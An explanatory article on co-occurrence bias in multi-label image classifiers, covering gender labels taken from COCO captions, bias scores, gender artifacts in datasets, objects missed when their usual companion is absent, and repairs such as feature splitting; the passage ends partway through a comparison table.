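# Co-occurrence bias in image classifiers: how objects become tied to gender and other attributes, and how training strengthens the tie

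## How a classifier learns to name several things in one picture

Co-occurrence bias is an error in how image-recognition software uses context. A program that should detect skis in a photograph bases its answer partly on whether there is a skier, because the two appeared together in almost every picture it learned from. The bias arises in multi-label classifiers, which give each label in a fixed list its own yes-or-no score for an image. Two labels co-occur when both are present in the same image. A classifier that relies on co-occurrence can miss skis leaning against a wall with no one nearby. If its list includes "man" and "woman", it can also get a person's gender wrong because of nearby objects.

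### From pixels to yes or no

A single-label classifier picks one name for a picture with one main object. The multi-label task is harder. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) define it in *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* as mapping an image to a list of zeros and ones, with one position per label. With 80 labels, a photograph of a skier with a backpack should produce ones for "person", "skis" and "backpack", and zeros for the other 77.

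The first part of the model, the backbone, is a large neural network that has usually had earlier training on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. It turns the pixels into features, a list of numbers that each rise when some visual pattern is present, such as a patch of snow or a bent knee. A final layer then computes one score per label. In the set-up that Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, describe, the layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

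score for skis = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

Here the x's are the D features of the image and the w's are the weights for the label "skis". Every label uses the same features but has its own weights. The sigmoid function then converts the score into a number p between 0 and 1. A score of 2 becomes 0.88, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −1 becomes 0.27.

The classifier reports skis when p is above a threshold, commonly 0.5 by default. With a lower threshold, it finds more skis but also reports more that are not there. The threshold also affects bias. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, examined a classifier that answered "man" for 75.6% of images when men were present in 71.2%. Without retraining it, they adjusted the threshold until the share of "man" answers matched the true share on a separate set of images.

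Training sets the weights. For each image and each label, a penalty called binary cross-entropy compares p with the true answer t, which is 1 if the label is present and 0 if absent. The penalty is −log p for a present label and −log(1 − p) for an absent one. If the picture contains skis, a p of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.13 and a p of 0.27 gives 1.31. The penalties add up over all labels and images, so missing an object or reporting one that isn't there raises the total.

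Researchers mostly evaluate the finished model with two metrics, mean average precision (mAP) and F1. To compute mAP, they rank the test images by the model's score for each label, calculate an average precision that is higher when images containing the object come first, and average the results over all labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model finds). Unlike mAP, it depends on the threshold for a "yes".

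### What the labels leave out

Each training step shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. With binary cross-entropy, the weight between feature k and "skis" changes in proportion to (t − p) × x_k, where t − p is the error and x_k is the strength of the feature. Neither factor indicates which part of the picture the feature came from. In a photograph of a skier labeled "person" and "skis", one feature responds to two long thin shapes on the snow and another to a crouching figure in a padded jacket. Both features are active and t − p is positive, so both features' weights for "skis" increase.

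Other photographs could undo some of this. Pictures of people without skis push down the weight on any feature that responds to people in general, but they do little against a feature that responds only to people dressed and posed like skiers. Pictures of skis alone would help, since they raise the weight on the thin shapes and leave the figure's weight unchanged, but there are very few of them. In COCO-Stuff, one of the standard datasets, Singh and colleagues counted 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 without. A model that recognised skiers but had never learned to separate out the skis would still be right on almost 99% of the ski pictures, and its mAP would hardly drop.

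Singh and colleagues stress that the training labels show which categories are present but not where they are. The usual architecture makes this worse because a pooling step before the final layer merges each feature's responses from all over the image into a single number, which removes most of the information about position.

Some classifiers model co-occurrence explicitly. ML-GCN, one of many such methods that Zhu and colleagues survey, estimates from the training set how often each pair of labels appears together, links the pairs above a cut-off, and passes information between linked labels. The classifier in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) has an explicit term for each pairing of an object with a gender. That paper also introduced the first measure of bias amplification, which occurs when a link between an object and a group is stronger in a model's predictions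 than in the reference data.

Experiments show that surroundings carry enough information for a network to learn from. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested agricultural image classifiers on patches that showed mostly background. They beat chance on six of eight datasets, and by a wide margin on four. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, covered each person with a solid rectangle and trained a network to predict the person's gender label from what was left. It scored 70.8% on COCO, against 93.4% with the whole picture, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Because this network trained on covered pictures, the result shows that the background contains cues to the gender label, but not how far an ordinary classifier relies on them when the person is visible.

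Context often helps a classifier identify objects. A small grey object is easier to identify as a computer mouse if there is a computer next to it, and Zhu and colleagues give the example of a "board" that is probably a snowboard in snow and a skateboard in a street. Designers still add context deliberately to raise accuracy. *Multi-label Classification with Panoptic Context Aggregation Networks* (2025), for example, combines cues from several ranges around each part of the image. But a model relies too much on context when it gives more weight to the objects that usually appear with an object than to the object itself. It then misses objects in unusual settings and reports absent ones in familiar settings.

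### Four collections of pictures

Most of the research uses COCO, short for Common Objects in Context. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, deliberately sought everyday scenes where objects appear together, rather than pictures of single objects. A search for "dog" on the photo site Flickr tended to return large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", and the results usually contained many other objects as well. They planned 91 object types and released 80. An average image contains 3.5 of the types, and only 10% of images contain just one, compared with over 60% in ImageNet and in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark. Crowd workers also outlined the objects, but ordinary multi-label training ignores their locations.

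COCO's 80 types are all "things", objects with a definite shape. *COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) added 91 classes of "stuff", shapeless background such as grass, sky or snow, for a total of 171 classes on the same 164,000 images. The stuff labels let researchers study an object's tie to its setting as well as to other objects. Caesar and colleagues recommend using such ties, since a metal thing in the sky is probably an aeroplane and one in the water is probably a boat.

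imSitu is about activities. Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016), in *Situation Recognition*, collected 126,102 pictures from Google image search for 504 verbs, and three crowd workers per picture filled in the roles that go with the verb. For a picture of sheep-shearing the verb is "clipping", the agent is a man, the tool is shears and the place is a field. The agent role is what makes the dataset useful for gender research, because it records who performs the activity. Many of the verbs do not concern people, so the 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues kept 212 of them and about 60,000 images.

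*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) describes CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of the faces of ten thousand celebrities. A professional labelling company gave each picture yes-or-no labels for forty attributes, including "Male", "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Heavy Makeup". Labels that occur together in CelebA therefore describe traits of the same face. The paper's model gave similar weights to "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup", which tend to occur together in the data.

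### Gender read from captions

COCO has a label for "person" but none for "man" or "woman", so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the five written captions for each image. An image counts as "man" if at least one caption contains the word "man" and none contains "woman", and the reverse for "woman". The rule discards images whose captions mention both and gives no label to images whose captions say only "a skier" or "a person". The team then dropped objects that appeared fewer than 100 times with a man or a woman, which cut the 80 types to 66. Meister and colleagues describe this use of captions as standard in work on reducing bias, so most results on COCO rely on it.

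Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, checked the caption rule by having three crowd workers judge the gender of each of 28,315 people in COCO photographs. Of the 5,413 images with a caption-based gender, the workers' answers matched the label in 66.3% and contradicted it in only 1.4%. The workers could not reliably assign a single gender to the other 32.3%, for instance because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women. The rule also missed many images, since the workers settled on one gender for 10,780 and the captions supplied the matching label for only 3,591 of them.

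Those doubtful cases matter, even if they are few, because their labels can contain the same error that researchers want to catch in the classifier. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) noticed that caption writers name a gender even when the picture doesn't show it, as when they write "man" for a snowboarder whose clothing hides any sign of it. The writer has inferred the gender from the scene, and a model that makes the same inference is scored as correct.

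Better annotation would not change the fact that the labels record onlookers' perceptions, since nobody asked the people in the photographs their gender. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, treats such labels as perceived binary gender and notes that neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from an image. In the 2021 check, the workers chose "unsure" for 26.6% of the people. They contradicted each other most often over children, hidden faces and people who did not match a stereotype, such as women with short hair. The caption rule has no category for non-binary people and leaves out many people whom observers find hard to classify. In this research, a "wrong gender" is a prediction that disagrees with an onlooker's judgment, and the findings hold for people whom onlookers easily sort into two groups.

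### Bias score and base rate

Once images have gender labels, we can measure the link between an object and a gender by counting. Zhao and colleagues define an object's bias score toward a group as the number of images that show the object with that group, divided by the number that show it with any of the groups. A score of 0.80 toward men means 80% of the people labeled by gender and pictured with the object are men. The base rate is how common a group or an object is in the whole dataset. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 images that each show one person labeled by gender.

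| Images | Men | Women | Share who are men | Part of all men's images | Part of all women's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 0.70 (base rate) | | |
| With a keyboard | 80 | 20 | 0.80 (bias score) | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| With skis | 84 | 36 | 0.70 (bias score) | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| With an oven | 55 | 45 | 0.55 (bias score) | 7.9% | 15.0% |

Keyboards, skis and ovens all have bias scores above one half, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a lean toward men. But the dataset has many more men than women, and after accounting for that, only keyboards lean toward men. Skis lean neither way, since they appear in 12% of men's pictures and 12% of women's. Ovens lean toward women, appearing in almost twice as large a share of women's pictures as of men's.

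The oven row is based on a real case. Wang and Russakovsky found that COCO has about 2.5 men for every woman and that ovens have a bias score of 0.56 toward men. Men and ovens appear together in 1.03% of the images, but would appear together in 1.29% if the two were unrelated. Ovens are therefore biased toward men according to the bias score, but toward women when compared with the base rate.

### Two directions of error

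Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a keyboard, so the correct output is "woman, keyboard". In an object-to-gender error, the keyboard raises the score for "man" and the output is "man, keyboard". In a gender-to-object error, the woman's appearance lowers the score for "keyboard" and the output is only "woman". Both errors remove a "woman, keyboard" pair from the predictions, which raises their bias score toward men, and counting the predicted pairs isn't enough to distinguish the two errors.

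Wang and Russakovsky compared the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released with the true labels to see whether the object prediction or the gender prediction was at fault. Among COCO images that contain a keyboard, 70% also contain a man, but the classifier predicted "man" in 78%. Among images that contain a man, 0.32% also contain a keyboard, but the classifier predicted "keyboard" in only 0.20%. The classifier was adding men to pictures of keyboards rather than keyboards to pictures of men, so the fault lay in the gender prediction.

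What a repair has to change depends on the direction of the error. If a developer deletes "man" and "woman" from the label list, all object-to-gender errors end, because the classifier no longer outputs a gender. It can still make gender-to-object errors, such as overlooking the keyboard in front of a woman.

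## Which objects appear with men and with women in the training images

Zhao and colleagues computed a bias score for each of their 66 COCO objects, and 86.6% of the objects leaned towards men. The average score was 0.65, or a little under two men for every woman. Twenty-five objects (37.9%) scored at least 0.7. Tennis rackets, snowboards, boats, keyboards and computer mice all leaned towards men. About nine objects leaned towards women, including knives, forks and spoons.

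The verbs in imSitu are split more evenly between the genders than the objects in COCO, but the imbalances are larger. Men are the more common agents (the people performing the action) for 64.6% of the 212 verbs. The average score for those verbs is 0.707, or about 2.4 men per woman. Almost half of all the verbs (46.95%) score at least 0.7 towards one gender. Driving, shooting and coaching lean heavily towards men, while shopping, washing and microwaving lean towards women. Women are also the agents in two thirds of the cooking pictures. imSitu is more informative than COCO because its labels name the agent, while COCO counts a woman and a fork as a pair even if she isn't touching the fork.

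### Correcting for the number of men

These percentages don't account for the base rate. Wang and Russakovsky counted 2.5 men per woman in COCO, so an object with no connection to gender would score about 0.71 towards men. Most of the objects that "lean towards men" score lower than that. Keyboards, for example, score 0.70, which means that pictures of keyboards contain men very slightly less often than the other pictures do.

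Zhao and colleagues set the cut-off for an extreme lean at 0.7, which is almost exactly the base rate. The 25 objects above it are therefore roughly the ones that appear with men more often than the number of men would predict. Most of the other 41 lean towards women or towards neither gender. Measured this way, the share of objects that lean towards men is far below the 86.6% calculated from the same counts.

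The correction is smaller for imSitu. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) used a selection of imSitu images in which 40.7% have a female label, so a verb with no link to gender would score about 0.59 towards men. Cooking scores 0.33, well below that.

The male majority does not seem to be a by-product of the caption rule. When Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had crowd workers judge people in COCO directly, the workers labelled 47.4% as men and 23.7% as women, still a ratio of two to one, and could not settle on a label for the rest. Darker-skinned women account for only 226 of the 15,762 images in that check, so COCO's associations with "women" come mostly from pictures of lighter-skinned women. Men also outnumber women in two other large collections. In OpenImages, a set of labelled photographs, Meister and colleagues put men's share at 62.9%. *Person-Centric Annotations of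 LAION-400M* (2025) reports men in about 42% of the boxes drawn around people and women in 35% in LAION-400M, a web-scraped collection for training image-text models.

### What a count of pairs leaves out

*REVISE* compares larger groups of objects and scenes. In COCO, women appear more often indoors, in places for shopping and dining, and with furniture, appliances and accessories. Men appear more often on sports fields, in water or snow, and with sports equipment and vehicles. OpenImages has similar patterns, with cosmetics, dolls and washing machines over-represented with women, and rugby balls, beer and bicycles with men.

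An object can appear equally often with men and women but play a different role with each, which a bias score for the object would miss. In OpenImages, men and women appear with an organ, the musical instrument, at rates that don't differ significantly. The REVISE team used the sizes of the person and the organ, and the distance between them in the image, to estimate how far apart they really were. The men tended to be playing the organ, while the women were often just in the same room. The team also found differences in setting that a bias score would miss. Men in sports uniforms tend to be playing outdoor sports such as baseball, whereas women in sports uniforms are often indoors or in swimsuits.

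Combining labels can reverse a skew. In imSitu, both the verb "unloading" and the location "indoors" lean towards men, but Zhao, Andrews and Xiang found that pictures with both labels lean towards women. In these pictures, women unload laundry or dishes, while men unload boxes or equipment. Most of the men labelled "unloading" are outdoors, unloading packages.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 pictures show people unloading outdoors, 60 of them with men, and 40 show people unloading indoors, 15 of them with men. "Unloading" then scores 0.63 for men (75 of 120), but unloading indoors scores only 0.38 (15 of 40). "Indoors" can still lean towards men overall if enough men appear in other indoor pictures, such as those of offices and workshops. A surplus of men in the dataset cannot explain the reversal, because it would raise every score.

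Such combinations are common because most COCO images have more than one object label. A classifier can learn from them even if someone has balanced the dataset one object at a time.

### Hiding the person

All these counts depend on which objects someone chose to label. Meister and colleagues asked how much of a picture, labelled or not, differs between images of men and images of women. They call these differences gender artifacts, meaning visual cues that correlate with the gender label and that a network can learn and a human can interpret. Their test with a rectangle over each person was one of a series. In each test, they removed a different part of the images, trained a new classifier on what was left, and tested it on images with the same part missing.

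The scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), in per cent. The AUC is the chance that the classifier correctly ranks one "female" and one "male" image drawn at random. A dash means that the comparison covers COCO only.

| What the classifier received | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 | 81.2 |
| The person, with the background blacked out | 92.7 | – |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6 | – |
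| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| The person's silhouette on a plain background | 74.8 | – |
| Only a rectangle where the person was | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 | – |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0 | – |
| The picture shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, in colour | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0 | 59.1 |
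| A list of the labelled objects, with no picture | 75.4 | 63.3 |

The person's appearance is by far the strongest cue. Blacking out the background lowers the AUC by less than one point, while covering the person with a rectangle lowers it by more than twenty. Every row is still above the chance level of 50%. The lowest scores are weak signals, since an AUC of 58% means that the classifier gets 42 pairs in 100 wrong. Still, it is odd that three numbers for average colour contain any information about gender.

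A comparison with grey images confirms that colour matters. At 28 × 28 pixels, the classifier scored 61.9% on colour images from COCO and 51.9% on grey ones, so shape no longer helped at that size. Meister and colleagues suggest that the colour difference comes from men on grassy sports fields and from close-ups of women, generally with lighter skin, but they did not test this separately.

Pose and size also differ. The poses that the classifier rated most "male" were small and active, such as jumping or playing a sport, while the most "female" were larger and standing still. On average, people labelled female took up 18% of the image and people labelled male 13%. *REVISE* reports the opposite for COCO, with men at 27% and women at 14%, so which gender appears larger remains unsettled.

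The classifier in the last row of the table was a weighted sum over COCO's 80 object labels, each marked present or absent. It scored higher than the network given images with the person covered by a rectangle, probably because the rectangle also hides whatever the person is wearing or holding. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest signs of a man, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears among the strongest signs of a woman. Information about gender is also spread across many objects. With 14 of the most gendered objects the classifier scored 72.1%, but 30 objects picked at random still gave 66.8%, and ten gave 58.0%.

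These cues appear in more than one dataset. A network trained on COCO with the people covered scored 60.7% on covered images from OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages scored 57.9% on COCO. The results were similar when the team balanced the number of men and women, so the surplus of men does not explain the cues.

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible, because many of the cues are objects and scenes that a classifier needs for its job. They examined an existing method that trains a network to erase the parts of an image that reveal gender. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% were on people, and it erased about a fifth of the background on average. Background fills most of a typical picture, so even random erasure would fall mainly there. The loss of a fifth of the background is stronger evidence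 than the 76.8% figure, because some of that background contains objects the classifier is supposed to find.

They recommend methods that take gender into account, such as training a separate classifier for each group, rather than methods that hide it. They also want developers to report accuracy separately for each group. They doubt that "gender" is the right name for what such a classifier predicts, because its output may be closer to the gender of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella.

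As with the covered pictures, the scores show that the cues exist but not that an ordinary classifier relies on them. Meister and colleagues make no causal claims and do not consider every artifact harmful.

### Where the skews come from

The skews are well documented, but their origins are much less so. In many cases the skews may well reflect real differences in behaviour, such as more men than women snowboarding. A count of labels cannot establish this, because the count would be the same if men and women snowboarded equally often but people took, uploaded or tagged more photographs of the men. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the datasets with outside figures on how many men and women do each activity.

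The way researchers collected the images may also have affected which objects appear with men and with women. COCO's pictures come from Flickr, where amateurs upload what they think is worth photographing. Lin and colleagues took at most five photos by the same photographer from any short period, which limits the influence of one person's album but not of habits that many photographers share. Their searches for pairs of objects, and for objects in particular scenes, also affected which things appear together.

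The imSitu pictures came through Google image search, so the search engine's ranking influenced which ones were collected. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) examines Google Images on a much larger scale, with up to 300 images for each of 36,124 search terms, and relates the share of male faces to how concrete the term is. If the two are linked, the choice of search terms can skew a dataset's gender balance before anyone labels a picture. But these are not the searches used for imSitu, and how much of its skew comes from the search engine is unknown.

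The evidence about the people who write the captions is firmer. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) gives more examples of the habit that Burns and colleagues noticed, of naming a gender that the picture does not show. Captioners described a surfer in choppy water and a blurred figure doing a motorcycle stunt as men. They described someone asleep under a blanket and someone sitting under a red umbrella by the sea as women.

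Bhargava also counted images of a single person whom some captions call male and others female. There are 615 of them among COCO's 118,288 training images. If we assume that four captions out of five are right when they agree, 77 of these images show a woman whom one writer mistook for a man, and 47 show a man whom one writer mistook for a woman, although COCO has far more men. Of the images in which at least four captions say "woman" and none uses a neutral word, about 2.5% have one caption that says "man". The reverse happens in about 0.9%. Bhargava suggests that writers expect to see men because the images contain so many, which is plausible but untested. Writers also use neutral words more often for men. When four captions name a gender, the fifth uses a neutral word such as "person" for 39% of men and 31% of women.

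How much these habits distort the bias scores is harder to determine. Outright mistakes cannot distort them much, because the crowd workers rarely contradicted the caption labels. Guesses could have a larger effect, because the workers could not reliably assign one gender in almost a third of those images. Bhargava had the impression that caption writers guess "man" far more often than "woman", but could not measure this without first separating guesses from real observations.

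*REVISE* found that when a person in OpenImages was too small for their gender to be clear, annotators labelled them male 69% of the time, especially on sports fields and in parks. Men make up about 63% of the dataset, so much of that figure could come from guessing the more common gender, but the concentration in sports scenes suggests that the setting also influenced the guesses. For COCO, recalculating the bias scores using only people whose gender the crowd workers agreed on would show how much of the snowboard's association with men comes from the captions.

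## Objects that are missed when their usual companion is absent

Researchers test whether an ordinary classifier depends on skews and background cues in its training images by removing an object's usual companion and checking whether the classifier still finds the object. Singh and colleagues tested objects such as skis, which COCO-Stuff almost never shows without a person. They reported 2,209 images of skis with a person, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the study from scratch and found that 2,209 is the total number of training images with skis, of which 2,180 show a person.

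### A ratio for each pair

Singh and colleagues measure how much an object b depends on a companion z with a ratio:

bias(b, z) = (average p for b in images with b and z) ÷ (average p for b in images with b but without z)

Here p is the probability that the trained classifier gives to b. Every image in the calculation contains b, so if the classifier ignored z and b were equally easy to detect in both sets, the ratio would be 1. Suppose the classifier gives skis probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 in three photographs with a skier, an average of 0.90, and 0.50 and 0.30 in two photographs of skis alone, an average of 0.40. Then bias(skis, person) is 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25. Swapping the two objects can change the ratio. In this example, bias(person, skis) could still be close to 1, because a classifier that detects skis poorly without people may still detect people well without skis.

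Unlike the bias score, which requires only label counts, this "pair bias" requires a classifier. It is also a weak measure for rare cases, because the ratio becomes very large when the lower average is close to zero. For baseball gloves and people it came to 339, and since an average probability can't exceed 1, gloves without a person must have averaged less than 0.003. Singh and colleagues computed the ratios on a held-out fifth of the training images. The whole training set has only 19 gloves without a person, so the 339 rests on about four images. Kim and colleagues got 31 for the same pair.

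For each object, Singh and colleagues considered only companions that appeared in at least 20% of the object's images, and chose the one with the highest ratio. They kept the 20 objects with the highest ratios.

### Skis, buses and eighteen others

The test set has 40,504 images. In the exclusive test of a pair, the classifier ranks images that show the object without its companion against all images that lack the object. The co-occurring test replaces the first group with images that show the object and its companion together. The table gives the average precision (AP) from the original study, in per cent, and the image counts from Kim and colleagues. The last column shows the exclusive AP after feature splitting, one of the two repairs that Singh and colleagues propose.

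| Object | Companion | Pair bias | Test images without / with companion | AP without | AP with | AP without, after feature splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | dining table | 1.76 | 1,514 / 1,449 | 33.0 | 68.1 | 27.4 |
| Wine glass | person | 1.80 | 304 / 548 | 35.0 | 57.9 | 35.1 |
| Handbag | person | 1.81 | 209 / 2,035 | 3.8 | 42.8 | 4.0 |
| Apple | fruit | 1.91 | 244 / 208 | 29.2 | 64.7 | 30.7 |
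| Car | road | 1.94 | 1,331 / 2,842 | 36.7 | 79.7 | 36.6 |
| Bus | road | 1.94 | 259 / 1,090 | 40.7 | 86.0 | 43.9 |
| Potted plant | vase | 1.99 | 1,058 / 482 | 37.2 | 50.0 | 36.5 |
| Spoon | bowl | 2.04 | 449 / 638 | 14.7 | 42.7 | 14.3 |
| Microwave | oven | 2.08 | 217 / 291 | 35.3 | 60.9 | 39.1 |
| Keyboard | mouse | 2.25 | 278 / 467 | 44.6 | 85.0 | 47.1 |
| Skis | person | 2.28 | 9 / 984 | 2.8 | 91.5 | 27.0 |
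| Clock | building | 2.39 | 840 / 835 | 49.6 | 84.5 | 45.5 |
| Sports ball | person | 2.45 | 55 / 1,269 | 12.1 | 75.5 | 22.5 |
| Remote | person | 2.45 | 357 / 656 | 23.7 | 70.5 | 21.2 |
| Snowboard | person | 2.86 | 11 / 522 | 2.1 | 73.0 | 6.5 |
| Toaster | ceiling | 3.70 | 44 / 30 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Hair drier | towel | 4.00 | 41 / 28 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Tennis racket | person | 4.15 | 10 / 1,180 | 53.5 | 97.6 | 61.7 |
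| Skateboard | person | 7.36 | 24 / 1,068 | 14.8 | 91.3 | 34.4 |
| Baseball glove | person | 339.15 | 9 / 820 | 12.3 | 91.0 | 34.0 |
| Mean | | | | 24.5 | 66.2 | 28.8 |

Skis are close to the worst case, with an AP of 91.5 when a person is present and 2.8 when nobody is. Their pair bias of 2.28 means that the classifier gives skis, on average, more than twice the probability when a person is in the picture.

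The drop is less dramatic for buses, whose usual companion is a surface, the road, rather than another object. Of the 2,790 training images with a bus, 507 have no road label, so the classifier had plenty of examples of buses without roads. Its AP still falls from 86.0 with a road to 40.7 without one. A shortage of training examples might explain the result for skis, but it is a poor explanation for buses.

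When Kim and colleagues made their own list with a retrained classifier, 18 of the 20 objects were the same, but some of the companions changed. For skis, snow (2.22) scored slightly higher than person (2.21). A picture of skis in a garage lacks both, so the named companion may represent a whole scene.

### How much of the gap is context

Across the 20 pairs, the standard classifier averages 24.5 on the exclusive test and 66.2 on the co-occurring test. Attributing the whole 42-point gap to missing companions would be a mistake.

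Part of the gap comes from the metric, because AP falls when the object is rarer among the test images. A classifier whose ski scores didn't depend on people might rank about half of the ski pictures of each kind above all but 20 of the 39,511 pictures without skis. At that point, the co-occurring ranking would contain 492 correct pictures and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 96%. The exclusive ranking would contain about five correct pictures and the same 20 wrong ones, a precision of 20%. AP would be much lower for the exclusive pictures even though the classifier treats both kinds alike.

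Six objects in the table (cups, apples, potted plants, clocks, toasters and hair driers) allow a rough check. They have at least as many exclusive test images as co-occurring ones, so rarity cannot lower their exclusive scores. Their scores average 26.4 without the companion and 46.4 with it, a gap of 20 points, which is about half the overall gap. These are different objects from skis and skateboards, so the comparison does not show that rarity causes the other half.

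Scores are noisy for objects with few exclusive images. Skis have only nine, so ranking one of them first adds at least 11 points of AP. The standard classifier's score for baseball gloves without their usual companion was 12.3 in the original study and 2.2 in the reproduction. The clock, bus and cup results, which rest on hundreds of images, differed by a few points at most between the two studies.

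The exclusive pictures may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the companion. For example, a clock on a building may be a large tower clock, while a clock pictured without a building may be a small dial on a kitchen wall. The surest way to rule this out is to change only the companion in the same picture. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) did this in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, using COCO's object outlines to hide the people in pictures that also contained a tennis racket. The classifier's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. On unedited pictures of rackets, the classifier was right about the racket in 86.6% of those with people and 41.2% of those without. Those figures are shares of racket pictures, so the rarity problem does not affect them. The researchers also added photographs from Google Images where needed to have at least 30 of each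 kind.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used a stricter comparison. They erased one object at a time from COCO photographs and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. A keyboard classifier ought to score a picture with the keyboard and no monitor higher than the same picture with the monitor and no keyboard. In one example it gave 1.99 to the picture with the keyboard and 4.67 to the one without it. Across all objects, this reversal occurred in 34% of cases when they counted the most damaging removal, and in 24% when they averaged over the removable companions. For computer mice it occurred in more than 90%, although the mouse classifier had an average precision of 88%. Filled-in patches can leave traces that disrupt a classifier, but both pictures in each comparison have such a patch.

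They also found that the classifier scored higher on average on pictures with only one labelled object (62% mAP) than on pictures with several (57%). But an object that is alone may be larger and more central, so these averages are weak evidence about a particular pair such as clocks and buildings.

No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the 42-point gap. The editing experiments show that part of it comes from dependence on the companion, and that this dependence is strong for rackets and mice. Zhu and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026. They called for measuring, among other things, how stable a prediction is when only the background changes, which is close to what Shetty and colleagues measured eight years earlier.

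Counting how often objects appear together in the training data does not reliably predict which ones a classifier will depend on to detect others. Plumb and colleagues looked at about 2,700 pairs and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Toothbrushes and people were among them, although people are no more common in toothbrush pictures than elsewhere. Some of the 29 patterns were negative, such as a cat counting as evidence against a tie. Objects can also be strongly linked in the training data without the classifier coming to depend on the link. In a controlled experiment, the team progressively strengthened the link between the objects in 13 pairs, and for five of those pairs the classifier lost little or no accuracy on balanced test pictures.

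### Keeping the maps apart

The first repair by Singh and colleagues uses class activation maps, which show the regions of an image that contribute to a label's score. Before the pooling step, each feature has a grid with one response per region. The label's map is the sum of these grids, each multiplied by the label's weight for that feature. If the map for "skis" is bright over the skier's jacket, the classifier is using the jacket as evidence for skis.

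During training, the repair takes each image that contains both a listed object and its companion, multiplies the two labels' maps region by region, and adds the sum of the products to the penalty. Suppose an image has four regions, with values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on the skis map and 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on the person map. The overlap is 0.18 + 0.54 = 0.72, and most of it comes from the third region, where the person is. If training lowers the skis value there from 0.6 to 0.1, the overlap drops to 0.27.

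The classifier could also lower the overlap by moving both maps to irrelevant patches of sky. A second penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping each map close to the one the standard classifier produced. With the published settings, Kim and colleagues got maps that had drifted off the objects and an exclusive mAP of only 24.6, barely above the standard classifier's 23.9. Increasing the second penalty's weight tenfold raised the mAP to 26.9.

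Separating the maps worsens recognition when the companion is present, because the area around a person contains useful information about skis. The co-occurring mAP fell from 66.2 to 64.9 in the original study. The method also makes little sense for pairs that occupy the same pixels, such as a person and a shirt.

### Splitting the features

The second repair lets the classifier use context when it is present. Singh and colleagues split the 2,048 features before the network's final layer, along with their weights, into two halves that each contribute part of an object's score.

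What happens next depends on the training image:

1. If it shows skis with a person, or no skis at all, both halves work and learn as usual.
2. If it shows skis without a person, the method replaces the second half's features with their recent average and blocks any change to that half's weights for skis. The first half has to account for the skis alone.
3. Errors on such exclusive images count for more. The multiplier is the square root of the number of co-occurring images divided by the number of exclusive ones, with a minimum of 3. For skis it is √(2,180 ÷ 29), or about 8.7. For buses the square root is only 2.1, so the minimum applies.

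At test time both halves are active for every image, and the classifier needs no information about which companions are present. Activation maps for each half suggest that the first concentrates on the object and the second on its surroundings, a pattern that Kim and colleagues also saw. Singh and colleagues wanted to keep at least some of the companion's information, unlike some repairs aimed at gender, which remove it altogether.

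Neither splitting nor the multiplier works by itself. In the reproduction, the standard classifier scored 23.9 on exclusive images, splitting alone scored 23.6, the multiplier alone scored 24.0, and the two together scored 28.1.

### Against cruder methods

Singh and colleagues compared their repairs with several simpler ones. Reweighting multiplies the penalty by ten whenever a listed object appears without its companion. Image removal deletes every training picture that contains a listed pair. Kim and colleagues found that this removes 29,332 of the 82,783 pictures. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) later reran the same methods in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, so there are three sets of results. Each cell gives exclusive mAP, then co-occurring mAP.

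| Method | Original, 2020 | Rerun, 2021 | Rerun, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 24.5 / 66.2 | 23.9 / 65.0 | 24.1 / 64.8 |
| Keeping the maps apart | 26.4 / 64.9 | 26.9 / 64.2 | 25.1 / 64.5 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 / 66.0 | 28.1 / 64.8 | 26.8 / 64.1 |
| Tenfold reweighting | 30.4 / 60.8 | 28.5 / 60.0 | 28.2 / 59.9 |
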